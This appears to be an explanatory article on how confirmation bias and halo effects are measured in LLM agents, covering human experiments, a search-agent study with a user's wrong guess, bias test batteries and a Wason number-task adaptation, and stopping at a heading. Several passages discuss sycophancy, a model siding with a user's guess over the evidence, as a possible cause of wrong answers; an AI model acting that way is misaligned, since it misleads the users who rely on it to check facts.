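# Confirmation bias and halo effects in LLM agents

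## What the two biases are and how they apply to a language-model agent

Confirmation bias and the halo effect are errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and the halo effect is the tendency to let one good or bad quality influence one's view of the others. Researchers now look for both in LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. An LLM agent is such a model working in steps, choosing actions such as searches or calls to other software and reading their results before choosing again. An agent often starts a task with an answer or impression, such as a user's guess, its own first attempt, a reviewer's note or a good opinion of someone. This can change what the agent looks for, how it weighs what it finds and what it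 decides.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built a small case of this kind. A user asks an agent who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, a fictional work, so the model is unlikely to know the answer from its training. The user adds a guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The right answer is Dagny Vantiel. The agent has a search tool that returns titles and snippets for up to three documents, and a reading tool that opens one document in full. It can make up to eight tool calls in total before it must answer and state its confidence from 0 to 100. Three documents in the collection are first-hand records from the time that name Vantiel, three are later records that name Corvane, and the rest are about other things.

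So the agent has what it needs to correct the user, and the user has asked it to. In Xiao and Yu's tests, wrong guesses like this one led some models to give many fewer correct answers and made no detectable difference to others.

### Confirmation bias and the halo effect in people

The usual reference for confirmation bias in humans is a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, *Confirmation Bias* (1998), which uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". Nickerson meant people who build a one-sided case without noticing, unlike a lawyer, who does it knowingly as part of the job. People treat evidence this way for opinions they cherish, but also for hypotheses they have no reason to care about. The second case matters for language models because a habit of attending to whichever hypothesis is in view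 might carry over to them quite easily, while an explanation based on pride or loyalty would be awkward to apply to a program.

Biased seeking happens before any evidence arrives. In one family of experiments that Nickerson reviewed, people about to meet a stranger had to find out whether the stranger was an extrovert. They tended to ask questions to which an extrovert would say yes, and some of those questions would get much the same answer from an introvert. (Peter Wason's number task, in which people test a guessed rule mostly on examples that fit it, is the classic laboratory version.)

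People can interpret evidence in a biased way even when they didn't search for it. In a 1983 experiment that Nickerson described, Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a school test. The group that believed the child came from a well-off home rated her work above her grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor one rated it below.

Nickerson's one-line definition of confirmation bias doesn't include biased recall, though he gave evidence for it later. FORRT's glossary entry *Confirmation bias* lists recall alongside seeking and interpreting. In a study by Deanna Kuhn, children and young adults recalled evidence as fitting their theories better than it had, because they misremembered either the evidence or the theory.

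*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on biased interpretation. Guess and Coppock (2020), who repeated it with online participants in 2014, describe the procedure in detail. Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half supporters and half opponents. These students each read about two fabricated studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. For each study, they first saw a card with only the result, then a second card with the method and some criticisms of it. They rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8.

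| Average rating of how well the study was done | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that the death penalty deters | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study finding that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |

In every column, readers gave the higher rating to the study that agreed with them. The 1979 opponents gave a low rating even to the study on their own side, but they rated the other one lower still. After reading only the result cards, both groups reported moving in the direction of the result they had just read. Once they had also read the methods and criticisms, supporters reported moving towards the death penalty after both studies, and opponents reported moving away from it after both. This fits Lord and colleagues' explanation that people take agreeable findings at face value and look for faults in disagreeable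 ones.

They also concluded that mixed evidence drives opposing camps further apart, a stronger claim that has held up much less well. The 1979 students reported their own change of mind, and there was no control group that saw different evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both camps moved towards the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that polarization does occur, but infrequently. So the finding of lopsided ratings is solid, but a person can call a study poor and still learn something from it. Similarly, a model's criticism of a document is not enough to establish whether the document changed its answer.

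The halo effect occurs when a judgement of one trait, or an overall impression, changes the judgement of a separate trait. For example, a manager might rate an employee's accuracy higher because the employee is charming, or an agent might score a job applicant's code higher because the covering letter was well written.

Halo effects and confirmation bias overlap. Nickerson's examples of confirmation bias include a 1950 study by Kelley, in which a description that students heard beforehand changed how sociable and friendly they found a guest lecturer. This is confirmation bias if the description led students to expect friendliness and they then saw it, but a halo effect if a generally good impression spread to friendliness. Confirmation bias concerns evidence about the belief itself, while a halo effect lets a judgment of one attribute influence the judgment of another that should be assessed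 on its own evidence.

### Where a belief enters the agent's work

Applying any of this to an agent requires knowing what an agent does between question and answer. In Xiao and Yu's setup the loop runs like this:

1. Software hands the model a prompt containing its instructions and the question. The guess about Corvane enters here.
2. The model writes an action, usually a search query. A query for the author of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables leaves the matter open, but a query with Corvane's name in it does not.
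3. The software runs the search and adds the titles and snippets it returns to the transcript.
4. The model reads the transcript, with the guess still in it, and chooses again. It can open a document, search for something else or stop. The record that names Vantiel may be sitting in the results, unopened.
5. The model gives its answer. It may have read the Vantiel record in full and still answer Corvane.

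An agent's belief can come from sources other than the user. Xiao and Yu also ran a version without the user's guess, in which the model had to state its own hypothesis before searching. An agent can pick up a belief from a previous agent's notes, a stored memory or a reviewer's verdict, or form one partway through a task from an early search result.

The human categories map onto this loop reasonably well. Biased seeking would appear in the queries and the choice of what to open, and biased interpretation in what the model concludes from a document. Remembering has a counterpart when an agent summarizes a long transcript and then works from the summary. A wrong final answer alone would not show at which step the agent went wrong, and Xiao and Yu accordingly record separately whether the search returned the counter-evidence, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent answered afterwards.

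In Xiao and Yu's setup, a mechanical effect can easily look like a preference. The search tool matches keywords, so if the model copies Corvane's name into its query, perhaps only because the user mentioned it, the tool will tend to return pages about Corvane. The agent will then see one-sided evidence without having favoured either side. Xiao and Yu say they cannot separate this effect from a preference. Both may damage the answer in the same way, but they might need different remedies.

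"Belief" is the other word that needs care. In these experiments it means something the model states or acts on, and nobody has to settle whether there is an inner experience behind it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, say outright that they use the word loosely, for what a model's output expresses. Researchers measure it in one of these ways:

- As a stated answer. Xiao and Yu have a second language model grade the agent's final message as correct, incorrect or no choice. A hedged answer counts if it leans towards one candidate.
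- As a probability. Because the confidence that models report is often unreliable, He and colleagues have another model read each stage of the reasoning and score the belief it expresses from 0 to 1.
- As a choice, such as which document to open or which example to test. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, make the model write down its current guess before each test, so that they can check whether the test fits the guess.

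These two measures can give different results. An agent might answer Vantiel with or without the user's guess, but report a confidence of 90 in one case and 60 in the other. Comparing only the answers would miss the guess's large effect on confidence.

### When relying on a prior belief becomes a bias

Not every influence of an initial belief is a bias. Outside the laboratory, a user's guess often contains useful information, which an agent would lose by ignoring it.

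Two unbiased agents can read the same evidence and give different answers if they have good reason to start from different probabilities. In Nickerson's account, how far an observation should change a belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds before the evidence by this ratio to get the odds after it. Suppose an agent gives Corvane a 60% chance of being the author because of the user's guess, then opens an old record naming Vantiel. Such a record is four times as likely to turn up if Vantiel was the author as if Corvane was. The odds on Corvane fall from 3:2 to 3:8, or about 27%, and the agent should answer Vantiel. An agent that started at 90%, with good reason, would end at about 69% and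 should still answer Corvane.

An agent is biased when its belief changes the weight it gives to evidence without good reason. If the first agent would count a record naming Corvane at its full factor of four, but counts an equally good record naming Vantiel at only 1.2 because it disagrees with the guess, it stays at about 56% and gives the wrong answer. The agent has then used its guess twice, once as the starting point and once as a reason to discount whatever contradicts it. An agent can also go wrong by becoming more confident because of evidence that fits a rival theory equally well. Nickerson described experiments in which people drew coloured beads from a bag and grew surer of their theory about its contents, although the theory and its rival made the draw equally probable. Similarly, an agent that searches only for Corvane, finds only Corvane and reports that it has checked claims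 more than its search can support.

The phrase "without good reason" is hard to apply, because a prior belief is sometimes a good reason to distrust a source. Someone who knows the boiling point of water will rightly suspect a thermometer that shows a different one. Nickerson reported a similar defence of scientists who are harsher on studies that contradict the dominant view in their field: they may believe, perhaps correctly, that such studies more often use poor methods. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even the polarization reported in 1979 is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. Nickerson also gave practical reasons for not dropping a belief at the first contrary fact. People may have good reasons for a belief that they cannot all state when asked, and believing something false may have very different consequences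 from rejecting something true. But he did not think this excused everything. In a 1975 experiment, Ross and colleagues told people that they were good at spotting fake suicide notes, and these people went on rating themselves highly after learning that the feedback had been arbitrary.

One transcript is therefore rarely enough to show whether an agent was biased, a point that He and colleagues make about belief change in general. They instead study belief entrenchment, the statistical tendency across many cases for beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean. Xiao and Yu hold the question and documents fixed and change only the guess. The guess adds no documents, and first-hand records support the right answer, so a systematic fall in accuracy is hard to defend as sensible caution.

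### Why one wrong answer can fit several biases

A fall in accuracy does not show which bias caused it. Three other biases resemble confirmation bias. Anchoring is the influence of a first number or item on a later judgement. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user or an authority because of what they said rather than because of the evidence. Choice-supportive bias is rating an option more highly because one has already chosen it. If the agent reports that Maren Corvane wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, any of these biases could be the cause.

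| Possible cause | Why the agent answers Corvane | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | It sought, opened or credited the documents for Corvane more than they deserved | Trace its searches and reading with and without the guess |
| Sycophancy | The user proposed Corvane | Attribute the same guess to someone whom the agent has no reason to please |
| Anchoring | Corvane's was the first name it met | Swap the order of the two names, with nobody endorsing either |
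| Choice-supportive bias | It had already settled on Corvane itself, say after the first document | Compare an answer that the agent chose with one that the experimenter assigned |

The causes can also work together. A model that tends to agree with users might do so by searching for support for what they said, in which case sycophancy would lead to a search with confirmation bias. Anchoring is easier to isolate. Xiao and Yu test it without a guess, by swapping the first two results on a page so that the document for the wrong candidate comes either first or second.

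They make no such claim about the guess itself. They write that the effect of a user's wrong guess is compatible with confirmation bias, with sycophancy and with plain trust in the user, which may be quite reasonable. Having the model state its own hypothesis removes the user as the source of the guess, but it does not give a clean comparison. The model's hypothesis might not be Corvane, and it might not be wrong, so the content of the belief can change along with its source.

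## How human bias experiments are adapted for language models

Xiao and Yu change only the user's guess and keep the question and documents fixed, a design psychologists have long used on people. The researcher writes a control version of a task and a treatment version that adds only the feature thought to cause the bias. If the answers to the two versions differ consistently, the feature is responsible, because nothing else has changed.

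Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used this design to test 20 language models for 30 biases. Their anchoring test is easy to follow because its treatment adds a single question.

### From a human study to a pair of prompts

To choose which human biases to test, Malberg and colleagues started from a chart of 188 and ranked them by how many management publications mentioned each one. They took the 30 most discussed after dropping a few. They dropped the placebo effect, for example, because they found no clear way to test it on a language model.

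One study tests each bias with a control and a treatment modelled on published experiments with people. In anchoring experiments, people often have to compare a quantity with a given number before they estimate it. In the adapted control, the model plays a marketing manager and chooses what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service package, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Before this choice, the treatment adds the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Software drew the 87 at random, so the number carries no information about the right allocation.

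A result from one pair of prompts might reflect only how a model handles marketing budgets, so both templates have gaps for the job, the organisation and the decision. OpenAI's GPT-4o filled these gaps five times for each of 200 management scenarios, which gave 1,000 pairs per bias. Matching gaps in the control and the treatment got the same text, so each pair still differed only in the question about 87%. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 of the 30,000 pairs by hand and found flaws in three.

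The model then answers the two versions in separate calls, so researchers can test the same model on both without one version affecting the answer to the other. A person who has just thought about 87% can't erase that thought before answering the second version, so psychologists often compare two different groups of people. Malberg and colleagues also reversed the order of the answer options in a random half of the tests, because models tend to favour options in certain positions.

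Finally, the researcher scores the difference within each pair and averages the scores over all the pairs, because two answers can differ by chance. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picks options at random, and its average score was about zero.

These experiments can show that a feature changed the model's answers, but whether the change counts as the bias the researcher had in mind depends on what the task makes the model do.

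### CogMir and the $1,000 cup

In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented CogMir, a framework for running classic social-psychology experiments with language models as the participants. Scripted text stands in for the other people in these experiments. Liu and colleagues tested seven models on seven effects, including confirmation bias and the halo effect.

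The score is a bias rate, M/N, where M is the number of answers that show the bias and N is the number of distinct queries multiplied by the number of times the experimenter asks each one. For example, if the experimenter asked 100 queries ten times each and 980 answers showed the bias, the rate would be 98%.

| Model | Confirmation bias (%) | Halo effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
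| GPT-3.5 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 98.9 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.7 | 94.9 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures do not describe current systems. Still, the rates in the confirmation-bias column are remarkably high. Seven models from four companies show the bias almost every time, while Nickerson's review describes it as a tendency in people.

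In the task behind the column, Liu and colleagues tell the model that it is assessing the market price of an item, such as a water cup, and that it thinks the cup is worth $1,000. The model then has to choose which of two offers, $50 or $250, is the price to pay. They do not say which choice counts as biased, but it is presumably $250, the offer closer to $1,000.

This could be called confirmation bias, because the two offers are evidence about what the cup is worth, and a model that prefers the higher one is favouring the evidence that conflicts least with its belief. However, the model never looks for evidence, and nothing indicates that one offer is better informed than the other. Both offers contradict the $1,000 figure, so there is no supporting evidence to overvalue. An unbiased reasoner that believed the cup was worth $1,000 would also find $250 more plausible than $50.

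Anchoring is a better description, since only the earlier number could pull the answer upwards. But the task doesn't establish anchoring either. Liu and colleagues describe no control for it, so the 100% rate doesn't show how often the same models would have picked $250 without the $1,000. They might have picked it quite often, because the prompt describes the $50 and $250 as "offers to buy this", and a seller would sensibly take the higher offer. In the sample prompts, $250 is also always option B, so a preference for the second option would produce the same result.

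Some fairly simple additions would separate these possibilities. Removing the $1,000 would give a baseline, replacing it with $10 would show whether the answer changes with the number, and swapping the two offers would show whether the model favors one position. To test confirmation bias, the experimenter would also have to give the model evidence to weigh, such as sales records of equal quality, some supporting a high price and others a low one.

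In a second version of the prompt, for simulated conversations, another speaker says "I think it is worth $1,000". The pronoun "I" makes this the speaker's belief rather than the model's, so a model that picks $250 might be deferring to the speaker, and the task could be measuring sycophancy instead.

CogMir's halo test doesn't measure the halo effect well either. In the sample prompt, the model considers options A and B of a multiple-choice question equally probable. A stranger named Ricky recommends B, and Hazel, the model's "bestie", recommends A. The model only decides whose advice to take and doesn't rate anybody's traits. When both answers seem equally likely, following a friend doesn't make the model less likely to be right, and a friend's advice may well be more reliable than a stranger's.

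This also makes Claude 3 Opus's rate of 4.3% hard to interpret. If the rate counts answers that follow the friend, a model that ignored both people and guessed would score about 50%. A score of 4.3% would mean that Claude 3 Opus almost always sided with the stranger, or that it often declined to choose. Liu and colleagues mention a control group for this test, but their sample prompts do not show it. So the rates, low for Claude 3 Opus and high for the other models, are not good evidence of which models had halo effects.

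### Measuring the size of a shift

Malberg and colleagues measure how far an answer moves between control and treatment, where CogMir counts biased answers. In the form that they use for most of their tests, the score is

m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the control, a₂ is the answer to the treatment, and k is either 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that the bias predicts. Dividing by the larger answer keeps the score between −1 and 1. (The full version first subtracts a reference value from each answer, for tests where the distance from some fixed point matters.)

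In their halo test, the model rates one attribute of an asset on a scale from 1 to 7. The treatment adds a positive or negative description of an independent attribute. Suppose the model rates the security of accounting software and gives it a 4 in the control. In the treatment, the prompt also praises the design of the software's menus, and the model gives a 6. Since a halo effect would raise the rating, k is −1, and the score is −1 × (4 − 6) / 6, or about 0.33. If the prompt had criticised the menus and the rating had fallen from 4 to 2, k would be 1 and the score would be (4 − 2) / 4, or 0.5.

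The formula gives different scores to a two-point rise and a two-point fall from the same rating. It also gives larger scores to shifts near the bottom of the scale, so a move from 2 to 1 scores 0.5 while a move from 7 to 6 scores about 0.14. An average score shows the direction of the effect, but a reader can't convert it back into points on the scale.

The halo effect averaged 0.34 across the 20 models, the sixth highest of the 30 biases. Every model had a positive score, from 0.14 for Meta's very small Llama 3.2 1B to 0.53 for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B. GPT-4o scored 0.33 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.20. This is much better evidence of a halo effect than CogMir's, because the model judges one attribute and the treatment changes only what it has read about another. The main doubt is whether the attributes are independent. A company that is careful with its menus may also be careful with security,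 so a small upward shift would be a reasonable inference. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and was instructed to keep them independent, so the quality of the test depends on how well it did this across 1,000 pairs.

In the confirmation-bias test, the prompt associates the model with a proposal and lists arguments against it. The model has not yet decided on the proposal in the control, but has in the treatment. In both cases, the model then states how many of the arguments are relevant, on a scale from 0% to 100%. A model that finds 80% of the arguments relevant in the control and 60% in the treatment would score (80 − 60) / 80, or 0.25.

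Malberg and colleagues ranked 30 biases by average score. Confirmation bias came thirteenth, below hyperbolic discounting (an excessive preference for immediate rewards), which averaged 0.24. Confirmation bias was weaker in these models than the halo effect, and GPT-4o, which scored 0.00, showed none on average.

This test has its own limitations. The control measures which arguments the model considers relevant while making a decision, and the treatment measures this afterward. An objection can reasonably become less relevant once a decision is final, so a drop from 80% to 60% need not be a bias. Lord, Ross and Lepper's students saw evidence on both sides, but this list contains only arguments against the proposal, so a model that became more dismissive of all arguments after deciding would also get a positive score. Finally, the model only read that it had made a decision, which may not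 have the same effect as an answer it worked out earlier in a task.

Confirmation bias was 100% in GPT-4 on one battery and zero in GPT-4o on the other, but the two batteries use tasks that have little in common. One makes the model choose between two prices after reading a third, and the other makes it judge objections to a plan. This difference could easily explain the whole gap, so the scores don't show that GPT-4o is less biased than GPT-4.

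### Where adapted tests go wrong

Bias scores near the top or bottom of a scale can hide differences in the strength of the bias. CogMir's confirmation-bias rates are so close to 100% that they can't be used to rank the models. They also might not reveal a remedy that halved the underlying tendency, if the remaining half were still enough to tip every choice. At the other end of the scale, six of CogMir's seven models scored exactly 0% on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a losing streak makes a win more likely, while GPT-3.5 scored 93.3%. When a task has only two options, the result shows whether an influence was strong enough to change the choice, but not how strong it was. Scales with seven or eleven options, like Malberg and colleagues', can detect smaller shifts.

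Models' training text also includes descriptions of famous experiments and their results, so a model might reproduce a bias because it learned how people behaved, or avoid it because it recognises the trick. CogMir's version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment may contain an example. Asch had actors give an obviously wrong answer to see whether the real participant would agree. Liu and colleagues gave models easy questions, such as the colour of an apple, after seven scripted people had answered. Mixtral-8x7b followed the majority in 1% of cases when all seven were wrong, but in 36.2% when one of the seven gave the right answer. People do the opposite and conform less once somebody dissents. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models treated a unanimous wrong answer as a deliberate trick. Recognition of Asch's experiment could also explain the result, but the test doesn't distinguish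 between the two explanations.

A preprint posted in August 2026, before peer review, tried to separate the effect of naming a classic experiment from the effect of using its textbook material. It covers conformity, anchoring and three other effects, but neither confirmation bias nor the halo effect, so only its method is relevant here. Each prompt either named the experiment or presented the same task as routine work, using either the textbook material or an invented equivalent. When the prompt did not name Asch's conformity experiment, the three models tested almost never followed a wrong majority. When it did, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed the majority in 83.3% of trials with the textbook material and 39.2% with invented material, while the two Llama models stayed near zero.

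One of those Llama models, Llama 3.3 70B, did conform in 46.2% of trials when the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as agreeable. The rate fell to 3.8% with invented material. We would expect roughly this drop if the model was repeating a result it had read about, but the invented task was also harder for the Llama models, which made mistakes on it even without the misleading majority.

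Inventing the material, as Xiao and Yu did with the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, is therefore a sensible precaution, but it can make a rational response look like bias. In the preprint's anchoring experiment, the first number typically had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities, which it already knew. For invented quantities, the model gave estimates very close to that number. The prompt contained no other information, so using the number may have been rational. Xiao and Yu's test avoids this problem because the search tool can find documents that support the right answer. CogMir's results also depend heavily on what the model knows. When all seven other participants chose the opposite answer, GPT-4 never followed them on questions with known answers, but did so 99.9% of the time on questions about the future.

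The wording of a test can also affect its results, even when the test includes many scenarios. Malberg and colleagues' 1,000 pairs for each bias all come from one pair of templates, so an odd phrase in a template appears 1,000 times. They also tested GPT-4o on templates it had filled in itself, which they acknowledge could have given it an advantage.

A test's position in a conversation can change the score. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) gave eight models test items for nine of the biases covered by Malberg and colleagues. They presented the items on their own, after a neutral user message, and after a user message that expressed a bias. The neutral message alone changed the average size of the score in every model, from a fall of 0.101 in Claude 3.5 Haiku to a rise of 0.086 in Llama 3.1 8B, about a quarter of that model's original score.

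The biased message reduced the average score in six of the eight models compared with the neutral message, though in one of the six the reduction was too small to be statistically reliable. A user message expressing a particular bias didn't produce more of that bias in the model than other biased messages did. Scores on the confirmation-bias items hardly changed with either kind of message. These results don't conflict with the damage that wrong guesses did in Xiao and Yu's tests, because a message can display biased reasoning without giving the model a wrong answer to the question.

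Weerasekara and colleagues conclude that tests without a conversation underestimate how biased models are in use, but their measure cannot establish this. They average the absolute value of the score, which ignores whether an answer moved in the direction the bias predicts. A model that scored 0.4 on half of its tests and −0.4 on the other half would show no bias on average but have an average absolute score of 0.4. In Malberg and colleagues' results, the program that answered at random had an average absolute score of 0.54, higher than any of the language models. A rise after a neutral message could therefore mean that the model became more biased or only that its answers became more erratic. Weerasekara and colleagues also describe the scoring in two ways, as Malberg and colleagues' ratio in the main text and as 0, 0.5 or 1 in an appendix. Their result is still a good reason to include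 a neutral message as a control in any test of how a user's words affect a model.

Experimenters often give the model a persona, a description of the character it should play, which can overwhelm the effect they meant to measure. The August preprint includes an experiment on whether a favour makes someone more willing to grant a burdensome request. With an agreeable persona, gpt-oss-120B granted the request every time, whether or not it had received a favour, and with a disagreeable persona it almost never did, which left the favour no room to make a difference. Less extreme personas can matter too. Malberg and colleagues' models always played managers of some kind, so their scores may not carry over to a model working as, say, a research assistant.

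A model can also fail to give a usable answer. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest halo score in Malberg and colleagues' battery, but it did not choose an option in 33% of its tests across all the biases. The researchers suspect that its answers involved little sound reasoning, so its low halo score probably reflects limited ability rather than fair judgement.

Refusals are a bigger problem when they are more common in one condition than in the other, because the remaining answers no longer form matched pairs. In the preprint's experiment on dividing points between two groups, the version that named the study and used the textbook groups had gpt-oss-120B refusing 23.8% of the time without a persona but about 2% with one. The software at first recorded these refusals as unreadable answers because the model's apologies contained curly apostrophes and the list of refusal phrases had straight ones.

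## Testing a hypothesis by looking for confirmation

In both test batteries described above, the experimenter writes the evidence into the prompt and the model only judges it. A test of whether the model seeks evidence in a biased way must let it choose its own evidence, so researchers have adapted a number puzzle from 1960.

### Wason's number task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, the students wrote down other triples of numbers, with a reason for choosing each one, and Wason told them whether each triple fitted. They announced a rule when they felt highly confident of it. If they were wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

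The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six of the 29 students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. Jhaveri and colleagues counted 21 students who eventually found it.

Suppose an agent doing this task guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tests 8-10-12. The answer is yes, as it would be under either the guess or the real rule. The likelihood ratio between the two is 1, so the agent should be no surer of its guess over the real rule, however many triples of this kind it tries. Next it tests 6-4-2. Both the guess and the real rule exclude this triple, so the answer is no and the guess remains possible. Then it tests 1-2-3. The guess excludes this triple too, but the answer is yes, which eliminates the guess. When a guess is narrower than the real rule, only a "yes" to a triple outside the guess can eliminate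 it.

A triple is compatible if it fits the student's current guess and incompatible if it does not. Wason used the students' written reasons to calculate each student's ratio of incompatible to compatible triples. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more triples before announcing a rule, an average of eight compared with fewer than four for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no incompatible triples.

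Hearing that they were wrong did not always help students find the rule. One student announced that the rule was adding two, then that the middle number was the average of the other two. Her third rule, that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gave the third, was the second rule in different words. She eventually gave up. Wason compared this habit of rewording a rejected rule to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on its pronunciation.

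### When a compatible test can refute the guess

Wason picked a rule so broad that the obvious guesses all fall inside it. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that the real rule can also be narrower than the guess. Suppose the guess is "numbers increasing by two" and the real rule is "consecutive even numbers". The triple 1-3-5 fits the guess, but the answer is no, so a compatible test has refuted it. Incompatible tests can't refute the guess here, because a triple that doesn't increase by two can't be a run of consecutive even numbers either.

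| Real rule, when the guess is "increasing by two" | Compatible test that refutes the guess | Incompatible test that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers (broader) | None | 2-4-7, which gets a "yes" |
| Three even numbers (overlapping) | 1-3-5, which gets a "no" | 4-6-2, which gets a "yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers (narrower) | 1-3-5, which gets a "no" | None |

Klayman and Ha use the term "positive test strategy" for the habit of testing cases where one expects a "yes". They argue that it is often the best way to find out that one is wrong. Imagine that 100 people out of 1,000 have a disease, and that a doctor's rule for spotting it picks out 100 people, of whom 60 have it. The rule has picked out 40 healthy people and missed 40 patients. The doctor has a 40% chance of finding a mistake by examining someone the rule picked out, but only about a 4% chance by examining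 one of the other 900, because the same number of mistakes is spread over a much larger group.

More generally, suppose the guess and the real rule each cover a share p of all cases. Then

(chance that a compatible test refutes the guess) / (chance that an incompatible test refutes it) = (1 − p) / p

In the example p is 0.1, so a compatible test is nine times as likely to expose a mistake. Compatible tests have the advantage whenever p is below a half, which Klayman and Ha think is usual outside the laboratory. The formula doesn't apply to Wason's task, because it requires the guess and the rule to be nearly the same size. Wason's rule covers about a sixth of all triples, and "even numbers rising by two" covers far fewer.

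I think this objection is decisive against treating every compatible test as a symptom of bias.

A researcher can call an agent's testing biased only if they also know how the agent's guess relates to the real rule, or at least what the agent could reasonably have expected.

### The number task for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues turned Wason's task into a game that software can run and score. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". The model is given only the triple. The test set has four groups of four rules, with five starting triples per group. Pairing each rule with each triple in its group makes 80 games.

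A game lasts 45 turns. In each turn the model states its current guess, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule. Unlike Wason's students, it never learns whether a guess is right, and it can't choose to stop. A game counts as solved if any guess is correct, even one the model later abandons.

To classify a test, a second language model translates the current guess into a short Python function, and the software runs this function on the proposed triple. If the guess is "strictly decreasing order", the function returns "true" for 9-6-3, which is therefore compatible, and "false" for 1-2-3. One of the researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197. The score for a model is then

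I:C = (sum of Iₑ over all games) / (sum of Cₑ over all games)

Here Iₑ and Cₑ are the numbers of incompatible and compatible tests in game e. They include only tests before the first correct guess, or all the tests if the model never finds the rule. A ratio of 0.14 means 14 incompatible tests for every 100 compatible ones. (Wason averaged a separate ratio for each student, so his figures are not directly comparable.)

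Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models. They ran three of them both with and without thinking mode, which made eleven settings in total. In thinking mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Solved, no thinking | Ratio, no thinking | Solved, thinking | Ratio, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
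| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.37 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | not tested | not tested | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | not tested | not tested | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 73% | 0.66 |

Every ratio is below 1, so every model proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones. GPT-4o did especially poorly. It solved nine games, all with its first guess, before running any tests. In the other 71 games, it never found the rule, despite 45 tests.

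### Why thinking helped without raising the ratio

Thinking mode made all three Qwen3 models more successful but cut their ratios by more than half. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come from reduced confirmation bias.

Their figures show that the gains came after the first guess. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B named the right rule on its first guess in 23% of games and found it after testing in another 10%. With thinking, it was right on its first guess in only 15% of games but found the rule after testing in another 26%. Since its first guesses were no better with thinking, it must have either learned more from the answers or chosen more useful tests.

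A compatible test can be very useful. In the game that starts from −9, 55, −71, a model that guesses "the middle number is the largest" could test 2, 8, 4. A "yes" would eliminate the other three rules in the group, and a "no" would refute the guess. The model could instead test −9, 57, −71, but that fits all four rules, so the result can't distinguish between them. Both tests count as compatible, so the ratio treats them as equally bad.

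Klayman and Ha's reverse case can also occur in these games. One group contains both "all positive" and "all prime numbers". If the hidden rule is "all prime numbers" and the model guesses "all positive", it can refute the guess with a compatible test, such as 8-6-4, but never with an incompatible one. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and say that they followed Wason because their hidden rules are generally broad. Many of the rules are broad, but "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1" are not.

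The ratio also depends on how many triples the guess covers. If a program picked triples at random while its guess was "at least one odd number", seven-eighths of its tests would be compatible with the guess and its ratio would be about 0.14, the same as Qwen3-32B's with thinking. Its ratio would be 7 if the guess were "all odd". A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model was guessing at the time, though the match doesn't mean that Qwen3-32B was testing at random.

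### Whether a higher ratio leads to success

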